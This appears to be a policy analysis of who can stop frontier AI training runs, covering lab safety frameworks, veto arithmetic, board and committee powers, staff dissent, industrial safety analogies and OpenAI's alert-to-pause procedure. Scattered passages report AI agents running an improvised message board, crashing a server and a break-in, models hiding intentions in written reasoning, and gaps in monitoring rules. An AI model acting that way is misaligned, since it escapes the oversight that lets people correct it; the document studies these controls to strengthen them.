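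The chief scientist can compare a warning with results from unreleased models and judge what the next run is likely to produce. That makes them well placed to halt a whole line of research, but they are probably too far from the daily work to catch a fault quickly. A mistaken stop would also set back their own research plan. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has publicly called for "extreme caution" and signed the July letter on pacing AI development. That suggests he would take a strong warning seriously, but it doesn't show how he would decide about a particular run.

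The chief executive can stop all of the company's training and knows more than anyone below about investors, governments and rivals, but hears the technical evidence last, after several managers have summarised it. The chief executive also answers for the full cost of a mistaken halt, which the earlier estimates put between $54 million and $350 million for 14 days. In an August interview that thezvi quoted, Altman gave "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models as the reason for slowing down.

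Employees described a different division of labour in a New York Times investigation, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. They said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. If so, Brockman or Stuckey could decide how to handle a warning about a sandbox long before it reached Altman.

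### Authority in the published policies

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. OpenAI added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

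The newer framework gives little guidance on stopping a run. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed to customers and, in some cases, to models in internal use, so it may not cover a model that is still in training. OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risk is too high. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the framework doesn't name the approver. It does list seven people or groups who may propose changes to the framework, including the general counsel and the chief compliance officer. Material changes must go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, but there is no similar rule on who must be told that a run has stopped.

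The framework also refers to an incident response plan, under which an employee can report a possible safety incident and a response team can then act to contain it. Containment could well include stopping a run, but the framework leaves open whether the team may do so if the head of the run objects.

The table compares the policies of five companies. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, it uses the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

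| Company and policy | Who judges the risk and who decides | Does the power to halt cover training? | Who must be told of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) and Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Safety Advisory Group advises; chief executive or a delegate decides | Yes, at the Critical level | Silent |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (2026) | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve continuing on a marginal-risk argument | Yes, but a pause depends on a significant lead | – |
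| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | – | Yes | – |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Stopping clause names nobody | Yes, if Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk | – |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | – | No, release only | – |

*A dash marks a point to check in the company's current policy. METR found accountability provisions in all five policies, so a dash does not mean that a policy is silent.*

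A marginal-risk argument is the claim that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose the same risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body outside Anthropic's management that helps choose its board. Requiring approval from the Trust and the board is a check on a decision to continue, but it doesn't give them the right to order a halt whenever they see a problem.

Meta's clause is the most direct. If a model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". The clause doesn't identify who decides that the model has reached the threshold or who decides that mitigation has failed. Whoever makes either decision could delay a halt by asking for another test. Google DeepMind's framework has thresholds for misalignment as well as misuse, which should make it easier to act on a model's behaviour during training. xAI describes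 thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", so it can choose not to apply them.

A clear right to withhold a release does not establish who can stop training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches customers. The Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in these decisions. A model could cause harm during research without ever being considered for internal use, so OpenAI needed a separate check on the training run itself.

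### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI proposed such a check on September 28. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe to begin or continue. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

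The fullest account of the procedure is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press report:

1. The training team completes its safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, which looks for flaws in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
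4. The leaders in charge of the run answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

Another Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, gives the same veto holders and rule on performance reviews. Mowshowitz also lists the three veto holders and the dissents, which he calls "pre-mortems". 卜 writes that OpenAI "requires" the rules, while IT之家 uses the Chinese word for "should", which fits guidelines better. Both Chinese reports say that OpenAI had begun applying the recommendations and expected to revise them.

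Part of this was in force by November. OpenAI wrote on November 18 that it had introduced safety cases, and CIOL reported that Control Room required an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent. But a company can require safety cases without giving each reviewer a veto, so neither statement confirms that the vetoes, the dissenting reports or the performance reviews were in operation.

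The dissenting report could be valuable because it gives one person the job of finding faults. Without it, researchers who criticise a colleague's run must do it in their spare time and at some social risk. But the dissenter in these accounts has no veto, and the team being criticised writes the reply. A dissenter who relies on the training team's evaluations may also repeat that team's mistakes. The company could reduce that risk by letting the dissenter order one new test. It could also leave the money already spent out of the file, since sunk costs can influence outsiders too.

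The guidelines cover only RL and exclude both internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also exclude pretraining, so the three vetoes would not give anyone the power to hold back a pretraining run.

They also leave out the chief information security officer, although a configuration error had set off OpenAI's most recent pause. The head of safety could veto on the officer's behalf, but would first have to hear about the fault and understand it. Mowshowitz wanted to add the board and members of the technical staff so that one level of management would not hold all the vetoes. Technical staff would learn of problems earlier, and the board would be less tied to the research schedule.

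One proposed rule would pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. But an acknowledgement would stop the countdown even if nobody had decided whether the run should continue. In the September incident, a reviewer acknowledged the alert and the run continued. A safer rule would keep the countdown going until someone with the authority to continue the run had recorded a decision to do so and the reason for it.

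### One veto, a majority or the chief executive

Letting any one reviewer halt a run makes a dangerous run less likely to get through, but also makes a safe one more likely to be stopped. Suppose three people judge each run independently, and each has a 70% chance of voting to stop a dangerous run and a 10% chance of voting to stop a safe one.

When any one of them can stop the run, the company misses a danger only if all three miss it, and it stops a safe run if even one of them is wrong:

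*dangers missed = 0.3³ = 2.7%*

*safe runs stopped = 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%*

Under majority rule, two of the three reviewers must agree to halt a run. The company then misses 21.6% of dangers and stops 2.8% of safe runs. A chief executive who decides alone, and is as accurate as one reviewer, misses 30% of dangers and stops 10% of safe runs.

The table uses the earlier costs of $80 million for each halt and $10 billion for the harm, and assumes that a halt always prevents the harm.

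| Who can stop the run | Dangers missed | Safe runs stopped | Average cost per run if 2% are dangerous | Average cost per run if 0.2% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three reviewers | 2.7% | 27.1% | $28 million | $22 million |
| Two of three reviewers | 21.6% | 2.8% | $47 million | $7 million |
| Chief executive alone | 30% | 10% | $69 million | $14 million |

The single veto costs least when 2% of runs are dangerous, and majority rule costs least when 0.2% are. The two cost the same at about 1%. Nobody knows the true share for frontier RL, so it is hard to choose between them on these figures alone.

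The company can make a mistaken veto cheaper by limiting it to a short pause. If each veto paused the run for one day, at a cost of $6.6 million, and a further test during that day settled the matter, letting a single reviewer veto would be better whenever more than about one run in 1,200 was dangerous. A sensible rule might let any reviewer impose a short pause alone but require wider agreement to extend it. The company would have to limit repeated one-day vetoes, or a single reviewer could stop a run indefinitely.

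In principle, a chief executive who hears all three opinions can do as well as the better rule in either case. If 2% of runs are dangerous, the chance of danger is 1.6% when one person votes to stop and two vote to continue. That is above the 0.8% threshold for an $80 million halt, so the run should stop. If only 0.2% of runs are dangerous, the same votes mean a 0.16% chance, and the run should continue. A second vote to stop raises the chance to 3.2%, which justifies a halt. The argument for binding vetoes is that a chief executive under pressure from investors and release dates may not apply the threshold honestly, or may never hear about the dissenting vote.

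The figures hold only if the reviewers make mistakes independently and are willing to use the veto. If all three rely on the same flawed evaluation and always vote alike, they miss 30% of dangers even when each has a veto. If fear for their careers cut each reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous run from 70% to 40%, the single-veto rule would miss 21.6% of dangers, the same as a majority vote among reviewers who felt free to object.

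### Shares, promotion and protection for those who object

Employees at AI companies often hold shares, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing in August for expected stock market listings, according to Axios. The direct cost of a halt gives these shareholders little reason to oppose one. If a company is worth $1 trillion, an $80 million halt reduces the value of an employee's $5 million stake by $400.

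How investors interpret the halt matters much more. If they took it as a sign that the company was falling behind and cut its value by 2%, the same employee would lose $100,000. An accident that cost the company $1 billion would reduce the employee's stake by only $5,000, unless investors reacted to that as well. On these numbers, an employee who cared only about money would oppose the halt even if an accident were certain without it. A stock market listing could make the problem worse, because the share price would show investors' reaction to the halt within hours but would never reflect the accident it prevented.

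Executives usually hold far larger stakes, so the same percentages mean more to them. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in an essay on the race to AGI that such decisions should include people without a conflict of interest, who do not have vast amounts of money or power at stake. He also thought that people who had spent years building something and making it safe would struggle to think critically about its dangers. This concern applies even to a head of safety with no shares. A company could reduce the financial conflict by paying some veto holders mostly in cash, but it would need someone from outside the project to address the attachment to the work.

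The prospect of promotion can influence employees more immediately than their shares do. Employees told The New York Times that, months before the July break-in, two colleagues had emailed executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no security protocols. OpenAI said it took all security reports and concerns seriously. The employees' account covers only one set of exchanges, but anyone who heard about them would have learned that management put releasing models on time ahead of monitoring them properly.

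David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier launches, resigned from OpenAI and criticised the same emphasis on speed. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thought necessary, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The halts of 2026 support that reply, though most came after an incident had done some harm or exposed a fault.

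Counting safety in performance reviews, as OpenAI proposed, could make leaders more willing to halt a run, but much depends on what the reviews measure. If leaders are marked down for every incident, they have a reason to classify incidents as minor, much as some lending officers refused to downgrade a troubled borrower. It would be better to assess how quickly leaders reported a problem and how well they had predicted it in their safety case. A leader who stopped a run on good evidence should get credit even if the danger turned out not to exist.

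People who raise concerns also need to know that they will keep their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that their safety concerns were not a reason for the firings, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers warned that the firings could discourage others from speaking openly.

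Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that OpenAI suspected three researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Some had used disappearing messages. The three disputed OpenAI's account and said they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had also raised concerns inside the company about new designs that might make models harder to understand or control. Neither outsiders nor colleagues can tell from this which side is right, and a colleague deciding whether to object to a training run may keep quiet whichever it is.

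An approved route to outside experts would let staff seek a second opinion without risking dismissal. Anthropic tells employees to share information with METR's evaluators, except on some subjects, including model architectures, which were at issue in the OpenAI case. In November, OpenAI signed agreements giving four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) access to checkpoints, training data and discussions with researchers. The agreements limit what the assessors can disclose. Apollo, for instance, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An employee could still alert an assessor to a problem, but the public might never learn of it.

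When OpenAI's research leaders defended the dismissals, they promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Anyone who can stop a run needs that assurance, preferably in writing and before the run begins. A company can check whether its staff believe it by counting mistaken halts. With the three reviewers in the earlier example, ten safe runs would have only about a 4% chance of passing without a mistaken veto. A company that sees no mistaken vetoes over that many safe runs might have unusually accurate reviewers, but it should also ask them whether they feel free to say no.

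## Whether a board or safety team can overrule the chief executive

A company's charter, policies and contracts determine who may order a halt, but the person with that right often follows the advice of whoever knows more. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how one person can hold the formal right to decide while another effectively controls the decision.

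### Why the better-informed party often decides

Their model has a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as a chief executive. The agent investigates several possible projects and recommends one. The principal can investigate too, at a cost in time and effort. Let *E* be the probability that the principal learns what every project is worth, and *e* the probability that the agent does. An informed principal picks the project she prefers. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his recommendation, because choosing for herself could turn out worse. The agent therefore has real authority with probability

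*(1 − E) × e*

Suppose a board learns the facts for itself 20% of the time and the chief executive knows them 90% of the time. The board then follows the chief executive's recommendation in 72% of decisions and uses its own judgement in 20%. In the other 8%, neither knows enough to propose anything.

A board that approves what it cannot check is not necessarily being careless. Before the cost of investigating, its expected payoff is

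*E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B*

where *B* is the value of its favourite project and α is the share of that value it can expect from the agent's favourite. If α is 0.8, the board in the example gets 78% of *B*. If it rejected every recommendation it couldn't check, it would get only 20%.

The model assumes that the agent's favourite project always benefits the principal, which may not be true of a dangerous training run. In an earlier example, a company would gain $200 million by finishing a run that might cause $10 billion in harm. A board with no information of its own should accept advice to continue only if it thinks the chance of that harm is below 2%. The model also assumes that nothing happens when nobody is informed, but a training run continues until someone stops it.

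Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift control to the agent even when the principal keeps the formal right to decide. The principal may have too many matters to supervise or too little time to investigate, or several superiors may have to agree before any of them can intervene. All three could easily apply to part-time directors who hear of a problem during a run. The agent may also tell the principal less if their aims differ and the principal can overrule the agent. A committee with a strong power to halt training might therefore hear about fewer problems, unless it has its own way of finding them.

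### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used its strongest formal power in November 2023, when it removed Altman as chief executive. A nonprofit controlled the company, and the nonprofit's six directors had a duty to its mission rather than to investors. The six were Altman; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

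1. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
2. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return. The talks failed on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.
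3. On Monday, Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, said it would hire Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too.
4. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, the new chair, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him.

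Altman's dismissal lasted less than five days. WilmerHale, a law firm, then reviewed it for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

Toner gave a different account in a podcast that May. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor replied that he was disappointed she kept returning to the matter, and pointed to the review's findings. The accounts differ about safety, but in both the directors had stopped trusting what the chief executive told them.

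Nobody disputed the directors' right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the decision last because the staff could leave together and had somewhere else to work. Employees also stood to lose money, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They would have had much less at risk from an order to pause one run for two weeks, so the episode is weak evidence about whether staff would obey such an order. It does suggest that a board should be able to settle a disagreement about a run without dismissing the chief executive.

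### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Two months later, the board formed a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of the four directors on the committee. Fortune (2024) pointed out that his role could attract scrutiny, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reported concerns that a panel of insiders would provide little independent oversight.

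After the committee's first 90 days, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the new membership did not include Altman. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board could now delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

The committee's powers became part of a legal agreement in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for a set of commitments. The main ones for a halt appear in the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025):

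- The foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee belongs to the foundation. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release.

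Neither the memorandum nor the summary in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) mentions halting a training run. The best argument that the committee could halt one relies on another clause of the memorandum. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and a contract between the foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. Continuing a dangerous run could count as such an action.

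Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and AI policy advocates critical of the restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. A committee that wanted to stop a run might first have to win a dispute over whether it had the power to do so, while the training continued.

The committee's power over releases has had some effect. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no pushback, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He testified before the July break-in at Hugging Face, so his testimony does not show how the committee would fare in a dispute over training.

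The months before the break-in suggest that formal power is of little use without information. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had been using an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the evaluations. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee, which could not have overruled the June 27 advice without hearing of it.

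In November, OpenAI wrote that its decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient at each stage of a model's development may be "overseen by" the committee. This wording would let the committee examine a run closely, but it doesn't require anyone to get the committee's consent before training continues.

The foundation could also replace the company's directors, who could then replace the chief executive. But most of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board as well, so they would be voting on their own removal. *Not For Private Gain* also noted that two directors appointed in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

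Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board on September 9. He and Kolter are the only two of its 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned campaign page critical of OpenAI. Christiano also joined the safety committee, which has the final say on releases, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026). He wrote that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the near term, and that OpenAI was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His expertise should make it harder for management to mislead the committee, but he can act only on problems he learns about.

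### Trusts and founders' votes at other developers

A company's board normally has the power to direct its business, so it can order the chief executive to stop a training run even if no safety policy mentions this. It can usually dismiss the chief executive too. How effective these powers are depends on who can replace the board.

| Body | Can it stop training? | Can it stop a release? | Can it replace the chief executive? |
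|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Unclear, depends on an unpublished contract | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Through the company's directors | Through its committee | Through the company's directors |
| Anthropic's board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only by refusing approval in certain cases | Only by refusing approval in certain cases | Through the directors it elects |
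| Alphabet's board | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the founders can replace the board |
| Meta's board | On paper | On paper | On paper, since Mark Zuckerberg can replace the board |
| SpaceX's board, for xAI | On paper | On paper | On paper, since Elon Musk can replace the board |

*Formal powers under ordinary company law and each company's published arrangements.*

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares, which gave them the right to elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. A large enough majority of the other shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Investors who bought shares in the November 2026 offering would need to check the company's current charter for the size of that majority.

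The Trust's main power is over who sits on the board. Management also needs the Trust's approval to continue on the basis of a marginal-risk argument, but not if it relies on some other argument. In that case, the trustees could press the directors they elected, or replace them, but either would probably take longer than a dispute over one run. There is no public case of the Trust or the board stopping a run against Amodei's wishes.

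At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares with ten votes each and together control roughly half of all votes. They could in principle back a safety team against the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking more independence through a separate legal structure and that Google had ended the talks.

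Zuckerberg is Meta's chair and chief executive, and he controls around 60% of the shareholder votes. If Meta's directors ordered him to stop a run, he could replace them. Meta's promise to stop development at its critical risk threshold therefore depends on whether he is willing to keep it.

Musk has similar control over xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026. He is SpaceX's chief executive and holds most of its votes. xAI's 2025 safety framework covered only releases, so a safety team there would have had no written rule on training to cite. It would also have had no independent board to appeal to. At both Meta and xAI, the effective checks on the chief executive come from staff who threaten to leave and from outside the company, mainly from regulators and courts.

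### Disputes between safety staff and leaders

A company can bypass a board that has the right to approve its releases. OpenAI and Microsoft once had such a board, the joint Deployment Safety Board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India, in its Bing search engine, without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model, but later confirmed that some had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

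In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush through tests of GPT-4o in about a week to meet a launch date. A company spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Staff under such pressure can complete the tests and still have too little time to understand a troubling result.

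Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, SiliconANGLE reported. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* attributed his departure to underinvestment in safety work and tensions with the company's leaders. Altman publicly agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The company announced its Safety and Security Committee later that month. Leike's resignation may have contributed to that decision, but the timing alone does not prove it.

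InternetUA reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development. The report included no response from Anthropic. InternetUA also reported that OpenAI had not answered a question about Kolter's view of the company's recent incidents.

The public record overrepresents disputes that staff lost, because an employee who persuades a manager to delay a test has no reason to resign or talk to a newspaper. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often safety teams get their way, but they show that leaders can agree with a critic in public, as Altman did with Leike, without giving the critic's team any power to stop work.

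### Stop authority in other fields

In a clinical trial, a data monitoring committee of outside experts can recommend stopping, but the sponsor, which pays for the trial and manages it, decides. The committee still has a great deal of influence because it sees the results for each treatment while the trial is running, which the sponsor usually does not. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can also order a halt.

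In 1989, the committee for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recommended stopping two drugs that doctors widely prescribed for irregular heartbeats. Of 730 patients taking them, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. The sponsor, an American government institute, accepted the advice. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee had real authority because it knew more than the sponsor. OpenAI's committee is in almost the opposite position, because it has formal power over releases but relies on company leaders to brief it about safety tests.

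Managers can overrule a warning before it reaches the person in charge, as happened before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C) because they feared that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers asked for time to discuss it privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement.

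Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission found that the senior NASA officials who approved the launch had not known of the engineers' objection. Managers had also wrongly expected the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe.

Seven more astronauts died in 2003, when Columbia broke up on its return to Earth. Foam had struck its wing during launch, and managers had not pursued engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. The investigation board recommended an independent technical authority to set safety requirements and approve every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. NASA then gave its engineering and safety officials a separate chain of command, which let them take disagreements up to the agency's head.

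That arrangement was tested in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because pieces of foam might still break off. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, approved the launch. Unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, he knew about the objections and took responsibility for rejecting them. The two objectors did not appeal, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if foam had damaged the shuttle. The flight succeeded, although one safe flight does not prove that Griffin was right.

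On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, every worker had the authority to stop work. On April 20, 2010, when the project was about six weeks behind schedule, the crew tested whether cement had sealed the well. Pressure rose in the drill pipe when it should have stayed at zero, a sign that oil and gas could still get in. The crew accepted a mistaken explanation for the reading and carried on. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people.

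The workers had permission to stop, but no rule required them to do so when a test result was unexplained, and they did not need a specialist outside the crew to agree before work continued. American rules introduced in 2013 require offshore operators to give every worker stop-work authority and to establish who has ultimate authority on a rig. This makes the chain of command clearer, but a worker still has to recognise the danger before using that authority.

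### What makes the authority usable

A committee that oversees training needs information that does not pass through the people it may have to overrule. It could receive monitoring alerts and test results at the same time as management, as monitoring committees do in clinical trials. It could also hear from OpenAI's four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing six people inside the company for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to undermine safeguards, according to thezvi. The same commentary argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Still, if Apollo reported directly to the safety committee, the directors could compare its findings with management's account.

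The committee also needs staff who can read such reports and order new tests. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Yet the 2025 memorandum entitles the foundation to the resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the foundation and the company cannot agree on what that means, the foundation's board decides. Cost is a poor excuse for leaving the committee without such staff. Ten specialists at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, about as much as leaving a 100,000-chip cluster idle for a day and a half at the rental price used earlier.

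Protected tenure matters most when following a committee's advice would cost the company a lot of money. The memorandum names Kolter as the first chair but gives him no fixed term. Under the memorandum, OpenAI must tell the California attorney general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but not about the removal of a member. A fixed term, with removal only for misconduct, would make it harder to replace a chair who had just stopped a profitable run. Independent funding of the kind Columbia's investigators proposed would give safety staff similar protection, provided the training team also had no control over their pay or promotion.

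Stopping by default would help a board as well as on-call staff. A training run would then match Aghion and Tirole's model, because work would stop when nobody knew enough to approve it. OpenAI moved in this direction with its September guidelines on safety cases. Help Net Security also reported that OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

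Part-time directors could hardly meet within 30 minutes, so a board committee is poorly suited to ordering an emergency halt. It is better suited to deciding whether to resume a run that staff have already paused. If the run stays paused until the committee agrees to resume it, management cannot keep training going by delaying the decision.

### The case for leaving the decision with the chief executive

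The chief executive is responsible for both the harm a model might do and the losses from halting its training, including lost customers and staff. A safety committee answers mainly for the harm, so it may order too many halts. Splitting power between them can also make it harder to tell who is accountable for an accident, since each can blame the other.

Aghion and Tirole offer another reason, which is that people work harder to learn about a decision when they know nobody will overrule them. A chief executive with full responsibility for halts might therefore ask harder questions about a run than one who expected a committee to catch mistakes. They also found that a subordinate whose aims are close to his superior's may share more information when the superior keeps control. This supports leaving the final decision with the chief executive if the safety team trusts the chief executive to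 consider its warnings fairly.

The halts of 2026 give the argument some support. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman presented the August pause as OpenAI's own decision, taken because its models were improving faster than its ability to make them safe. Amodei announced Anthropic's hold himself. No public evidence shows that a board forced either decision, so chief executives will sometimes accept the cost of a halt.

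But Altman's pause followed a serious break-in, and a chief executive who acts after an incident may still be too slow to prevent one. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the company's September halt a good decision but asked whether the public could trust companies to weigh risks the way it would want when a competitor is close behind. Her concern applies to every developer in the race, even if its chief executive is sincere.

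One compromise would let either the chief executive or the committee stop a run, and require both to agree before it continued after a serious warning. Suppose each independently stops 70% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones, as the reviewers did in the earlier example. Together they would miss 9% of dangerous runs, compared with 30% for the chief executive alone, but they would stop 19% of safe runs instead of 10%.

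If a halt costs $80 million and a harm costs $10 billion, the joint rule costs an average of $34 million per run when 2% of runs are dangerous, while letting the chief executive decide alone costs $69 million. When only 0.2% are dangerous, the joint rule costs $17 million and letting the chief executive decide alone costs $14 million. The two rules cost the same when about one run in 290 is dangerous. These figures assume that the committee judges the evidence for itself. If it sees only the chief executive's briefing, it will probably repeat the chief executive's mistakes, and requiring its signature will add little protection.

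## From alert to shutdown

Someone with the authority to halt a run still has to hear about the problem in time, and the order then has to reach every machine working on the job. There are six steps between a warning and a stopped run:

1. Detection: a monitor picks up something suspicious in the model's activity.
2. Alert: the monitor sends a message to the staff on call.
3. Acknowledgement: a person confirms that they have seen the alert and are looking into it.
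4. Judgement: someone decides whether the danger is serious enough to stop the run.
5. Stop order: a person or an automatic control instructs the computing system to end the job.
6. Confirmation: staff check that every part of the job has ended.

The total delay is the sum of the delays at all six steps, so a faster alarm helps little if the judgement takes hours. Any step can also fail on its own. Before the July break-in, for example, OpenAI staff noticed suspicious activity but judged that they didn't need to stop it.

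Detection depends partly on what the model writes while it works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI uses reviewer models to examine a model's reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can then read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in. Fortune noted research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that written reasoning does not always reflect a model's actual goals. OpenAI said it had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

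### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI set time limits for these steps in August 2026. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the alert has the highest priority and goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively rule out a real violation within another 30 minutes.

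The rule leaves some gaps. The first 30 minutes begin when the monitor detects the activity, which may be long after it started. The duty to pause applies only to highest-priority alerts, so it may never arise if the monitor assigns a violation too low a priority. And people must carry out the pause, so the run continues if they do nothing.

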